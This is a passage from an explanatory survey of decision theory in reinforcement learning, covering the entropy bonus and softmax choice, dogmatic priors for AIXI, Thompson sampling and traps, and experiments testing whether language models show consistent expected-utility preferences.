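H(π) = −(π₁ log π₁ + π₂ log π₂ + …)

It is 0 if one action is certain and log n if n actions are equally likely. The value of the state is then

V = π₁q₁ + π₂q₂ + … + H(π)/β.

The softmax probabilities make this sum as large as possible, and its maximum is

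V = (1/β) log(exp(βq₁) + exp(βq₂) + …).

Suppose β = 1 and three actions have values of 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.718, so the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The average value is 0.576 and the entropy is 0.975, so the state is worth their sum, 1.551, which is more than its best action is worth. If the environment drew the action with the same probabilities, the draw would be worth 0.576 under the independence axiom.

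According to the same survey, researchers introduced the bonus in 1991 as a practical way to stop programs from settling on one action too early, and its decision-theoretic foundations came decades later. The bonus has a mixed record. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results in training language models both with and without it, while *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that it can lead to worse policies in complex control tasks.

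### Separate axioms for chance and choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to reconcile the bonus with expected utility by separating chance from choice. Independence applies only to chance, meaning lotteries that the environment runs over plans that never randomise. Together with dynamic consistency, it yields the reward formula from Pitis's earlier work, with a discount factor that may depend on the state and action. Four other conditions govern the agent's own choices:

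- Ratio condition: the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- Value condition: an action's probability depends only on how much value the state would lose if that action were removed. The same function must apply whatever other actions are available.
- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

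The ratio and value conditions are both forms of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the principle that other available options should not affect a comparison. IIA differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

The softmax rule follows from the ratio condition and policy monotonicity. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when one is better by d. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂. The ratios multiply along this chain, so

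ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

For example, if an advantage of 1 makes an action three times as likely, an advantage of 2 must make it nine times as likely. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd), and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the softmax rule. The argument needs at least three actions, because with two there is no chain of comparisons and other increasing functions would also work.

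### How the value condition produces the bonus

Let f(p) be the value the state loses when the agent can no longer take an action that had probability p. By the ratio condition, the remaining actions keep their proportions, so each of their probabilities is divided by 1 − p. Now remove two actions, with probabilities p and t. The total loss is the same in either order:

f(p) + f(t/(1 − p)) = f(t) + f(p/(1 − t))

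A state with only two actions provides another equation. Removing either action leaves a state worth exactly as much as the other action, so V = q₁ + f(π₂) = q₂ + f(π₁), and therefore

f(π₁) − f(π₂) = q₁ − q₂.

Pitis proves that, given monotonicity, only one function satisfies both equations:

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p)

In the example, removing one of the actions worth 0 lowers the state's value by −log(1 − 0.212) = 0.238, from 1.551 to 1.313. The other action worth 0 now has probability 0.269, and removing it lowers the value by another 0.313, to 1, with only the best action left. Adding the actions back one at a time gives the logarithmic formula for V, which already includes the entropy bonus.

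Inserting this value into the reward formula gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × the expected value of (1/β) log(exp(βQ(s′, a₁)) + exp(βQ(s′, a₂)) + …)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm. For this step, Pitis must also assume that the agent averages over possible next states in the usual way, even though their values now include bonuses.

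The axioms don't determine β. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by 10. Pitis shows that raising β never lowers the agent's expected return from its actual rewards. With a fixed discount factor γ and n actions, this return falls short of the best possible by at most log n/(β(1 − γ)). For three actions and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 11 when β = 1 and about 0.11 when β = 100.

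### Copying an action

Suppose the agent has only two actions, with values 1 and 0. With β = 1, it takes the better one with probability 0.731, and the state's value is 1.313. Adding an exact copy of the worse action lowers that probability to 0.576 and raises the state's value to 1.551, even though the agent can't do anything new.

The bonuses accumulate over a lifetime. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has two buttons, neither of which ever gives a reward. Each step adds a bonus of log 2, so this life is worth 0.693/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93. A life with a single button that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step is worth only 5, so the agent would prefer the two buttons that give no reward.

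The economist Gerard Debreu raised the problem of near-copies in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it by asking language models to choose among three answers. When they pooled the choices over many prompts, a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The ratio condition implies that it should take votes from all the answers in proportion to their shares. Pitis offers the condition as advice to designers, so this result doesn't refute it, but Pitis accepts that the condition is unsuitable for similar actions. If a program chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase one another, the softmax rule gives those ten a combined probability of about 91%.

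One solution is to divide each action's weight by its number of copies. In the example, the weights become 2.718, 1/2 and 1/2, which restores the probability of 0.731 and the value of 1.313. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) does this with an estimate of how similar the options are. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) changes the entropy bonus so that actions with the same effect count as one. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions and applying the ratio condition within each group.

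These solutions all require the designer to know which actions are alike, which is easy for two buttons on the same wire but much harder for two similar sentences. Savage's theory had a comparable difficulty, since somebody had to choose suitable states before applying the axioms.

### ε-greedy choice

A simpler way to randomise is ε-greedy choice. The agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all the actions, including the best. Suppose ε = 0.1. The table shows how its treatment of two actions, worth 1 and 0, depends on what else is available:

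| Third action | Probability of the action worth 1 | Probability of the action worth 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Worth 0 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 28 |
| Worth 2 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 1 |

The ratio condition fails, and in the last row policy monotonicity fails too. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the ratio would be 2.718 in every row. The softmax rule has an advantage if some mistakes are much worse than others, because an ε-greedy agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one.

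But ε-greedy choice is less affected by duplicate actions, so satisfying the ratio condition is not always an improvement. The ε-greedy agent still takes the best action at least 90% of the time, however many useless actions a designer adds. With 100 actions worth 0, the softmax agent takes the action worth 1 less than 3% of the time.

Both rules also ignore how much the agent knows. If it has tried one action a thousand times and another never, but estimates the value of both at 0, the softmax rule gives them the same probability, whereas the optimistic agents described earlier would try the unfamiliar one. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) shows that methods related to the entropy bonus can perform poorly on simple tasks because they ignore the agent's uncertainty.

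### How strong is the value condition?

An agent can follow the softmax rule without valuing states by the soft Bellman equation. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, study agents that subtract κ log n from the value of a choice among n actions, where κ measures their dislike of large menus. With κ = 0 the agent has the usual entropy bonus, and with κ = 1 a second, equally good action adds nothing. The table compares four ways to value a state, with β = 1 and the same softmax probabilities throughout:

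| Value of the state | Actions worth 1 and 0 | Actions worth 1, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best action | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average | 0.731 | 0.576 |
| Average plus entropy bonus (κ = 0) | 1.313 | 1.551 |
| The same, minus log n (κ = 1) | 0.620 | 0.453 |

Only the version with the full entropy bonus satisfies the value condition. Under the other three, the agent loses nothing when one of several equally good actions is removed, whether that action's probability was 1/2 or 1/10, so the loss can't determine the probability. In effect, an agent that satisfies the value condition can't regard a duplicate action as worthless. Anyone who finds the two-button agent absurd therefore has a reason to reject the condition.

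Pitis concedes that the condition is strong and that the theorem relies heavily on it, and offers two alternatives. One requires that a small improvement in an action raise the state's value in proportion to the action's probability. The other assumes from the start that the agent maximises expected value plus a separate term for each probability, a form that Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2014) study in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*. Given the other assumptions, each alternative is equivalent to the original condition, so both lead to the same two-button agent.

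A practical argument against the plain average is that it can make value estimates unstable. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, found a small environment in which a softmax agent that values states this way has two sets of self-consistent values, and its estimates keep jumping between them. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution if every discount factor is below 1. But Asadi and Littman's replacement, which uses the κ = 1 formula, also has only one solution, so stability alone doesn't justify the bonus.

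### Is being able to choose worth that much?

Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of choosing an action rather than having it imposed. An agent that picks its own action at random can still change its mind, unlike one whose action is decided by an external lottery.

This justifies some bonus, but not one this large. In the example with values of 1, 0 and 0, the agent gains the most from changing its mind if it then takes the best action every time. That would be worth 1 − 0.576 = 0.424 more than the lottery, but the bonus is 0.975.

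A larger premium makes sense if the agent learns something just before it acts. Suppose two actions are each worth 1 or −1, depending on separate fair coin tosses, and the agent sees both tosses before choosing. Each action is worth 0 on average, but the agent can get 1 unless both tosses go badly, so having the choice is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 1 = 0.5. If one action is a copy of the other, both always have the same value, so having both is worth 0.

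If these last-minute surprises are independent and follow the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices have exactly the softmax frequencies. The average value of the action it takes also matches the logarithmic formula, apart from a constant. This gives the bonus a clear meaning and explains why it fails for copies, whose surprises are not independent. But this agent always takes the best action given what it has just learned. Its choices look random only to someone who can't see the surprises, and it never has to violate the independence axiom. Pitis mentions noisy estimates of value as a possible foundation for the theory and accepts that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable.

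Fudenberg and Strzalecki's results on timing are also evidence against interpreting the bonus as the value of flexibility. Suppose an agent will receive one of two equally good prizes at step 10 and can choose between them now or one step later. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the bonus is 0.693 if the agent chooses now, but worth 0.624 today if it chooses later. The agent therefore chooses now, although someone who valued flexibility would rather wait in case they learned something about the prizes.

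## Does obeying the axioms guarantee that an agent does well?

A gambler who is certain that a fair coin will land heads can satisfy every axiom of rational preference. Over a lifetime, such mistakes can be worse than in a single bet, because an agent's beliefs determine what it tries and therefore what it can find out.

### A belief that the agent never tests

Suppose an agent's current policy yields a reward of 0.1 at every step. The agent is 99% sure that deviating from this policy, even once, would bring a reward of 0 forever. It assigns the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that deviating would bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The expected reward from deviating is therefore 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per step, a tenth of what the agent already gets, so it keeps to its policy.

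Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.1 per step for as long as the agent does this, so nothing it sees can change its probabilities. If the hopeful hypothesis is true, after a million steps the agent will have earned 100,000 instead of 1,000,000, and it will still be 99% sure that it was right.

A longer life doesn't help. In the earlier example with two options, a long-lived agent tried the unknown one because a failed trial wasted only one step. Here the agent expects that if a trial fails, it will lose everything it would have earned later, so the potential loss grows in proportion to the length of its life.

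This agent has a single prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and keeps to its plan. Its choice would be sensible if it had good evidence for the 99%, such as having watched other agents deviate. But an arbitrary prior satisfies the axioms just as well as a well-founded one.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can have the same problem, even though its prior covers every computable environment. The cause is the dogmatic prior mentioned earlier. To construct such a prior, take any computable policy π, and let ξ be the mixture of environments that AIXI would normally use. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent departs from π, and then gives 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives ν and ξ weights in the ratio 1 to ε. Their predictions agree while the agent follows π, so their probabilities stay at

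1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

When values lie between 0 and 1, departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the probabilities of ν and ξ are about 99% and 1%, as in the example.

The policy can be very poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only one bit in three right, while tossing a coin would get half right.

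AIXI's preference for simple environments doesn't prevent this, because simplicity depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter calculate that a language that produces the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run any program from the ordinary language. They consider such languages unnatural. However, if we require a short translation to and from some reference language, we still have to decide how to choose the reference.

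Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. For example, an agent with two buttons and ten steps to live might believe that a fair coin toss before each step decides whether the buttons swap functions. Both buttons then have the same expected results, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If the buttons in fact never swap, the agent can't learn this, because it believes the tosses are independent.

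These problems don't arise in some smaller classes of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter report that in this class, a Bayesian agent's value converges to the best possible value if the agent's planning horizon grows without limit.

### Every policy is undominated

Wald's theorem suggested a way to criticise a policy without choosing a prior, by looking for another policy that dominates it. A policy that no other dominates is called Pareto optimal. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

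Suppose the can robot always waits, and someone claims that another policy dominates this one. The other policy must act differently at some step, say by searching at step 5. Consider an environment where both policies get the same observations and rewards until then. From step 5 on, the robot gets 1 at every step if it waited at step 5, and 0 if it searched. A short program can generate this environment, so it belongs to the class. With γ = 0.9, the other policy does worse in this environment by 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.6, so it doesn't dominate waiting.

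Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because for any policy and any rival, there is one in which the policy does better than the rival. They are simple enough to belong to many smaller classes too, so looking for dominated policies is useful only if the designer has reason to exclude them. The earlier example with two offices had only two possibilities, and a coin toss between searching and waiting dominated alternating.

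### Heaven and hell

Suppose an agent's first action is to press one of two buttons, and its choice settles its whole future. One button leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. In one environment the left button leads to heaven, and in another the right button does. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in.

If the agent presses the left button with probability p, it expects p per step in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so it expects at most 1/2 per step in at least one of them. An agent that doesn't randomise gets nothing in one of them.

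An agent's regret is the reward it loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. Here no agent can guarantee an expected regret below T/2 after T steps. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues) credits Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* with the general point that traps make worst-case regret grow in proportion to time.

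This limit applies to every agent, so it is not specific to those that obey the axioms. Any guarantee must either exclude such environments or compare the agent only with what is still possible after its past actions, as the error bounds for optimistic agents do. The second kind of guarantee can be very weak. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that kills itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on. This agent counts as optimal in the long run because no later action could do better.

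We can also judge agents by their average performance. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's value across all computable environments, weighted by a prior like AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But suppose we give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI then scores close to 0, while other policies score close to 1. Under another choice of weights, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

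### Any behaviour maximises some utility

An observer who may also choose the agent's utility function can make any deterministic policy look rational. Define the utility of a history h as

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

The policy then has an expected utility of 1, whatever the agent believes about its environment. Any policy with a chance of acting differently has a lower expected utility. A can robot that drives in circles until its battery runs flat therefore maximises expected utility. Ranking lotteries over histories by the expected value of this utility also satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

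Economists have a similar result that relies on beliefs instead of strange tastes. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, imagines an observer who sees what an agent does but knows nothing about its preferences or beliefs. Suppose a walker takes an umbrella on Monday, leaves it at home on Tuesday and Wednesday, and takes it again on Thursday. Let the utility be 1 for having the umbrella in the rain or not having it in the sun, and 0 otherwise. If the walker thought the probability of rain was 3/4 on Monday and Thursday and 1/4 on the other two days, every choice maximised expected utility, whatever the weather turned out to be.

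In AI, Rohin Shah made this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. Richard Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right. The essay gives two definitions of coherent preferences, one about momentary states of the world and the other about whole histories. Ngo later lost confidence in these definitions but still stood by the essay's main argument.

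The usual reply is that the axioms have content once we say what utility may depend on, so it matters whether utility depends on states or histories. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from Amsterdam to Bangkok, $50 to go on to Cardiff and $50 to return to Amsterdam. If only the traveller's final city and money matter, and more money is better, the traveller has wasted $150. If utility may depend on the whole history, the traveller may have wanted a round trip.

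This reply seems right, but the axioms don't supply the restriction, so it has to come from knowledge about the agent. A restriction can also be too narrow and exclude reasonable goals that depend on the past, such as that of Machina's mother, who wants both children to have had a fair chance.

Knowing something about the walker's beliefs can also help. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the observer knows that the walker treats the days as interchangeable and began with an open mind about how often it rains. The walker's probability of rain must then approach 0.3. Unless the two options happen to be equally good at exactly 0.3, a walker with fixed utilities should eventually either always take the umbrella or always leave it, so one who keeps switching at random does not fit the theory.

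According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the argument that Shah criticised starts from the premise that an agent does best by giving consistent values to the things it cares about, whatever those things are, and maximising the expected sum of those values. This gives an agent that already has goals a reason to become more consistent, but it doesn't show that an agent has goals.

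In reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the rewards, so an observer can't invent a utility function to justify the agent's behavior. But the observer can still choose the prior, and as we saw earlier, every deterministic policy with a finite horizon is optimal for some prior. Sunehag and Hutter's strict axioms avoid this problem only because they also cover the agent's choices under other rewards, which an observer of a single task never sees.

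### Thompson sampling

Some agents have stronger guarantees than a Bayesian agent. One uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing treatments in medical trials. The agent has a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But it then draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true, instead of maximising its expected reward.

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which each of several options, or "arms", succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each arm, the agent draws a possible success rate from the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, where S and F are the arm's successes and failures so far. The agent then pulls the arm with the highest draw.

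Suppose one arm has succeeded three times out of four, and the agent has never tried the other. Their expected success rates are 2/3 and 1/2, so an agent that looks only one step ahead pulls the first. Thompson sampling pulls the untried arm with probability 1/3. As evidence accumulates, the draws for each arm cluster around its true rate, and the agent explores less. With K arms and T steps, the expected regret is at most of the order of √(KT ln T). Quadrupling the number of steps only about doubles this bound, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

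Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended the method to any countable class of environments:

1. Draw an environment from the current probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to include nearly all of the discount weight. With γ = 0.9, 44 steps include 99% of it.
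3. Update the probabilities and draw again.

The agent with the 99% belief would draw the hopeful hypothesis about once in 100 draws, so it would deviate after about 4,400 steps on average. If the hopeful hypothesis is true, the agent would earn 1 per step from then on.

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. If the true environment has a positive prior probability, the expected gap between the best value still available and the value of the agent's policy tends to zero over time.

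The proof relies on the fact that the probability of the true environment never fades to zero. The agent therefore keeps drawing it and trying its best policy. In time, the hypotheses that remain likely come to agree with the truth about the policies the agent keeps trying. Suppose the agent draws environment ρ, and ρ agrees with the true environment to within δ about two policies, the best one for ρ and the truly best one. Then

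true value of ρ's best policy ≥ its value in ρ − δ ≥ value in ρ of the truly best policy − δ ≥ best true value − 2δ.

As the agent learns, δ becomes small with high probability.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the mistakes may never stop completely. For example, if a locked door might open at any future time, a Thompson sampler keeps trying it forever, though less and less often.

### When does total regret stay small?

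The theorem compares the agent only with what is still possible, so even an agent stuck in hell, where every policy earns the minimum reward forever, satisfies it. To limit total regret, Leike and colleagues also require the environment to be recoverable. This means that an agent that behaves badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy can expect almost as much future value as if it had followed that policy all along. The discount weights must be positive and never increase from one step to the next, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time. Under these conditions, average regret per step tends to zero.

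Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose the can robot needs five steps to get back from a bad corner of the office. With γ = 0.9, the next five steps always carry 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the remaining discount weight, so being in the corner never becomes less harmful. If the effective horizon keeps growing, those five steps' share of the remaining weight shrinks towards zero.

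In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) proved a sharper result for finite problems that restart after every H steps. With S states, A actions and K episodes, the expected regret of posterior sampling grows like √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as K increases. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The result holds for any prior, no matter how the agent's beliefs about different parts of the problem depend on one another. But the restarts rule out permanent traps. The expected regret is also an average over environments drawn from the agent's own prior, so it can be low even if the agent does badly in an environment that the prior makes almost impossible.

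### Why a Bayesian agent would not sample

A Bayesian agent averages over environments and picks the policy with the best average. Thompson sampling instead averages over the policies that are best in each environment, as Leike and colleagues put it. The agent in the first example believes that deviating would reduce its expected income by nine tenths, but under Thompson sampling it eventually deviates anyway. If the 99% hypothesis is true, it ends up in hell.

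Thompson sampling can be wasteful even without traps. In a version of an example from Leike and colleagues, a bandit has 101 arms. The first always pays 0.99. One of the other 100 pays 1 and the rest pay 0, and the agent considers each of the 100 equally likely to be the good one. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 always pulls the first arm. A Thompson sampler that draws again after every step never pulls the first arm, because that arm is not the best one under any hypothesis. It tries about 50 arms that pay 0, on average, before it finds the good one. After 100 steps, the Bayesian agent has earned 1 less than it would have by always pulling the best arm, and the sampler about 50 less. The sampler needs roughly 4,950 steps to catch up.

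An agent that obeys the axioms can still do badly over a long life. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) discusses the Gittins index policy, which is Bayes-optimal for discounted bandits with independent arms but may pull the best arm only finitely many times and then settle for a worse one. That can be reasonable for an agent that discounts, because the benefit of finding the best arm mostly comes later, when rewards count for less. If later rewards count equally, the policy can do far worse than Thompson sampling.

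Thompson sampling also misses some information that takes only one step to get. Suppose the bandit has one more arm, which gives a reward of 0 and reveals which arm gives a reward of 1. A Bayesian agent that doesn't discount and has more than 100 steps left would pull it once. The Thompson sampler never does, because it acts as if the hypothesis it draws is true, and each hypothesis already specifies which arm is best.

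### Exploring a world with traps

An agent that is sure to find the best policy in every environment has to try the traps too, since any trap might hide something valuable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, for agents whose value in every computable environment converges, with probability 1, to the best still available. If the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it.

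One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent therefore either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated, and they argue that it would mean a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, just as a person who could do nothing dangerous couldn't even have a pen.

One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. In a small simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee depends on the mentor's judgement, because a mentor who doesn't recognise a trap can lead Mentee into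 it.

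## Do trained AI agents behave as the axioms require?

The theorems assume that agents have consistent preferences or a prior. A trained neural network has only weights adjusted by training, so experiments are needed to find out whether it behaves like one of those agents. Researchers have studied whether trained systems choose consistently, whether they act as if they had a model of the world, and whether they pursue reward.

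### Testing language models on the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models questions based on each of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: the model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then answers again with the options in the other order. It fails if its choice depends on the order or if it calls the options incomparable.
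- Transitivity: the model compares three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth at the cost of a life, and staying silent at the cost of a life. It fails if its answers form a cycle.
- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery that pays $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. It should switch to the lottery only once.
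- Independence: the model compares two lotteries, then compares them again after each is mixed with the same third one. It fails if its preference reverses.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. But for continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so those questions mainly test whether a model can calculate what serves a given goal. Some are also easy. One offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both lotteries. Even an agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which violates independence in Allais's choices, would pick the $30 lottery.

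Without a stated goal, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B was almost risk-neutral about money, but it never gambled when prompted to act mildly afraid. Its choices over time were stranger, because it required a smaller premium for longer waits. The larger Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for longer waits, as one would expect.

Such answers may not express preferences. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B chose $30, but its reasoning included the claim that an AI can't receive money, the possible answer "Indifferent", and the question of which answer the user expected.

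### Fitting a utility function to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that no prompt had specified. They asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".

The models didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

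P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answers by coin toss. This is strong evidence that the answers share an order, but not that they are fully transitive. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 0.1% rate would mean about 20,000 cycles.

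Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries and found that the larger a model was, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the expected utility of the prizes. This test is stricter than the axioms in one respect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the distances between utilities from choices between lotteries, while Mazeika and colleagues derive them from how often the model picks one outcome over another. A perfectly consistent agent could therefore fail the test if the random variation in its choices didn't follow the assumed formula.

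### When a model always answers "A"

Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. Tak and colleagues would count this as a violation of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues average the answers from the two orders and count the result as indifference. In support, they report that GPT-4o consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices that weren't used in the fitting.

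These results show that the "A" answers are compatible with meaningful preferences, but they don't show that the answers express indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money at $3,100. If it kept answering "A" for every amount from, say, $2,500 to $4,000, the car and the money would be incomparable, like Bangkok and the traveller's lottery tickets. The results cover only three widely spaced amounts, so they can't distinguish indifference from incomparability.

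*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. This could hide a systematic violation, because Allais's pattern would also appear as a few badly predicted choices. However, the fitted utilities held up well when the researchers translated the questions, changed the labels or placed the questions after long software logs.

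Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found less consistency in a related task, where language models put numbers on a person's preferences. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be willing to pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers to such questions. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it matters for any agent that acts on a user's behalf.

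### From rankings to behaviour over time

A consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models did no better work when success would bring about an outcome they ranked high than one they ranked low. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates preferences from choices among actions with uncertain results. These estimates describe later actions substantially better than models' stated preferences do.

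All of these tests use separate choices or tasks, so they don't show whether a model would carry out a long plan. Mazeika and colleagues come closest to testing this, with 20 small two-step processes. In one kind of example, one first state leads to a good ending with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.2. If a good ending is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the two states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this structure better, which suggests that they value some states for what those states lead to. However, the models rated the states without having to act in them.

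Another experiment offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount up to 60 months later. Its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, which weights a payment by a factor such as 1/(1 + delay). An agent in an earlier example abandoned its plan because it discounted this way. The experiment didn't show whether the model would do the same, because GPT-4o answered every question from the standpoint of the present. To test this, one could offer the same two payments a year before the earlier one is due and again on the day itself.

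### Networks that learn like a Bayesian agent

Evidence about sequences of actions comes from much simpler networks. In meta-learning, a network trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution. Its weights then stay fixed, so it can learn about a new task only by storing information in its memory.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argues that training a policy for high average return across many tasks should produce a nearly Bayes-optimal agent. A policy's average return over the training tasks is its expected return under a prior that matches how often each task occurs. So if training finds the policy with the highest average return, it has also found the best policy for that prior, even if the designer never wrote the prior down.

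In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. They chose tasks whose Bayes-optimal solution they could calculate, and each task lasted 20 steps. The ten networks trained on each task behaved almost identically to that solution. In the bandits, which require exploration, the networks earned nearly the same rewards as the Bayes-optimal agent.

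Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with what a Bayesian agent needs to remember, which for a bandit whose arms either succeed or fail is the number of successes and failures on each arm. They could translate between the two quite accurately. But untrained networks matched about as well on some measures, so the behaviour is the stronger evidence.

This experiment is the closest of these to Sunehag and Hutter's setting, because the network's policy covers every history in a short life. It also shows that an agent can learn its prior from its training tasks. But the result covers only tasks from the training distribution. If a network trained only on bandits whose first arm was always better, even a perfectly learned prior would give it no reason to test the second.

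### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode a model of its environment. The theorem is about the agent's policy, so it applies however the agent was trained.

Suppose the can robot's searches succeed with probability 0.8. We give it a choice of two goals for its next 100 searches:

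- Press the left button first, then find a can at most k times.
- Press the right button first, then find a can more than k times.

The robot can't change its chance of success on each search, so it should pick the more likely goal. That means pressing right if k is 60 and left if k is 90. An ideal robot switches when k reaches 80, and this switching point shows that the probability is 0.8. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole environment.

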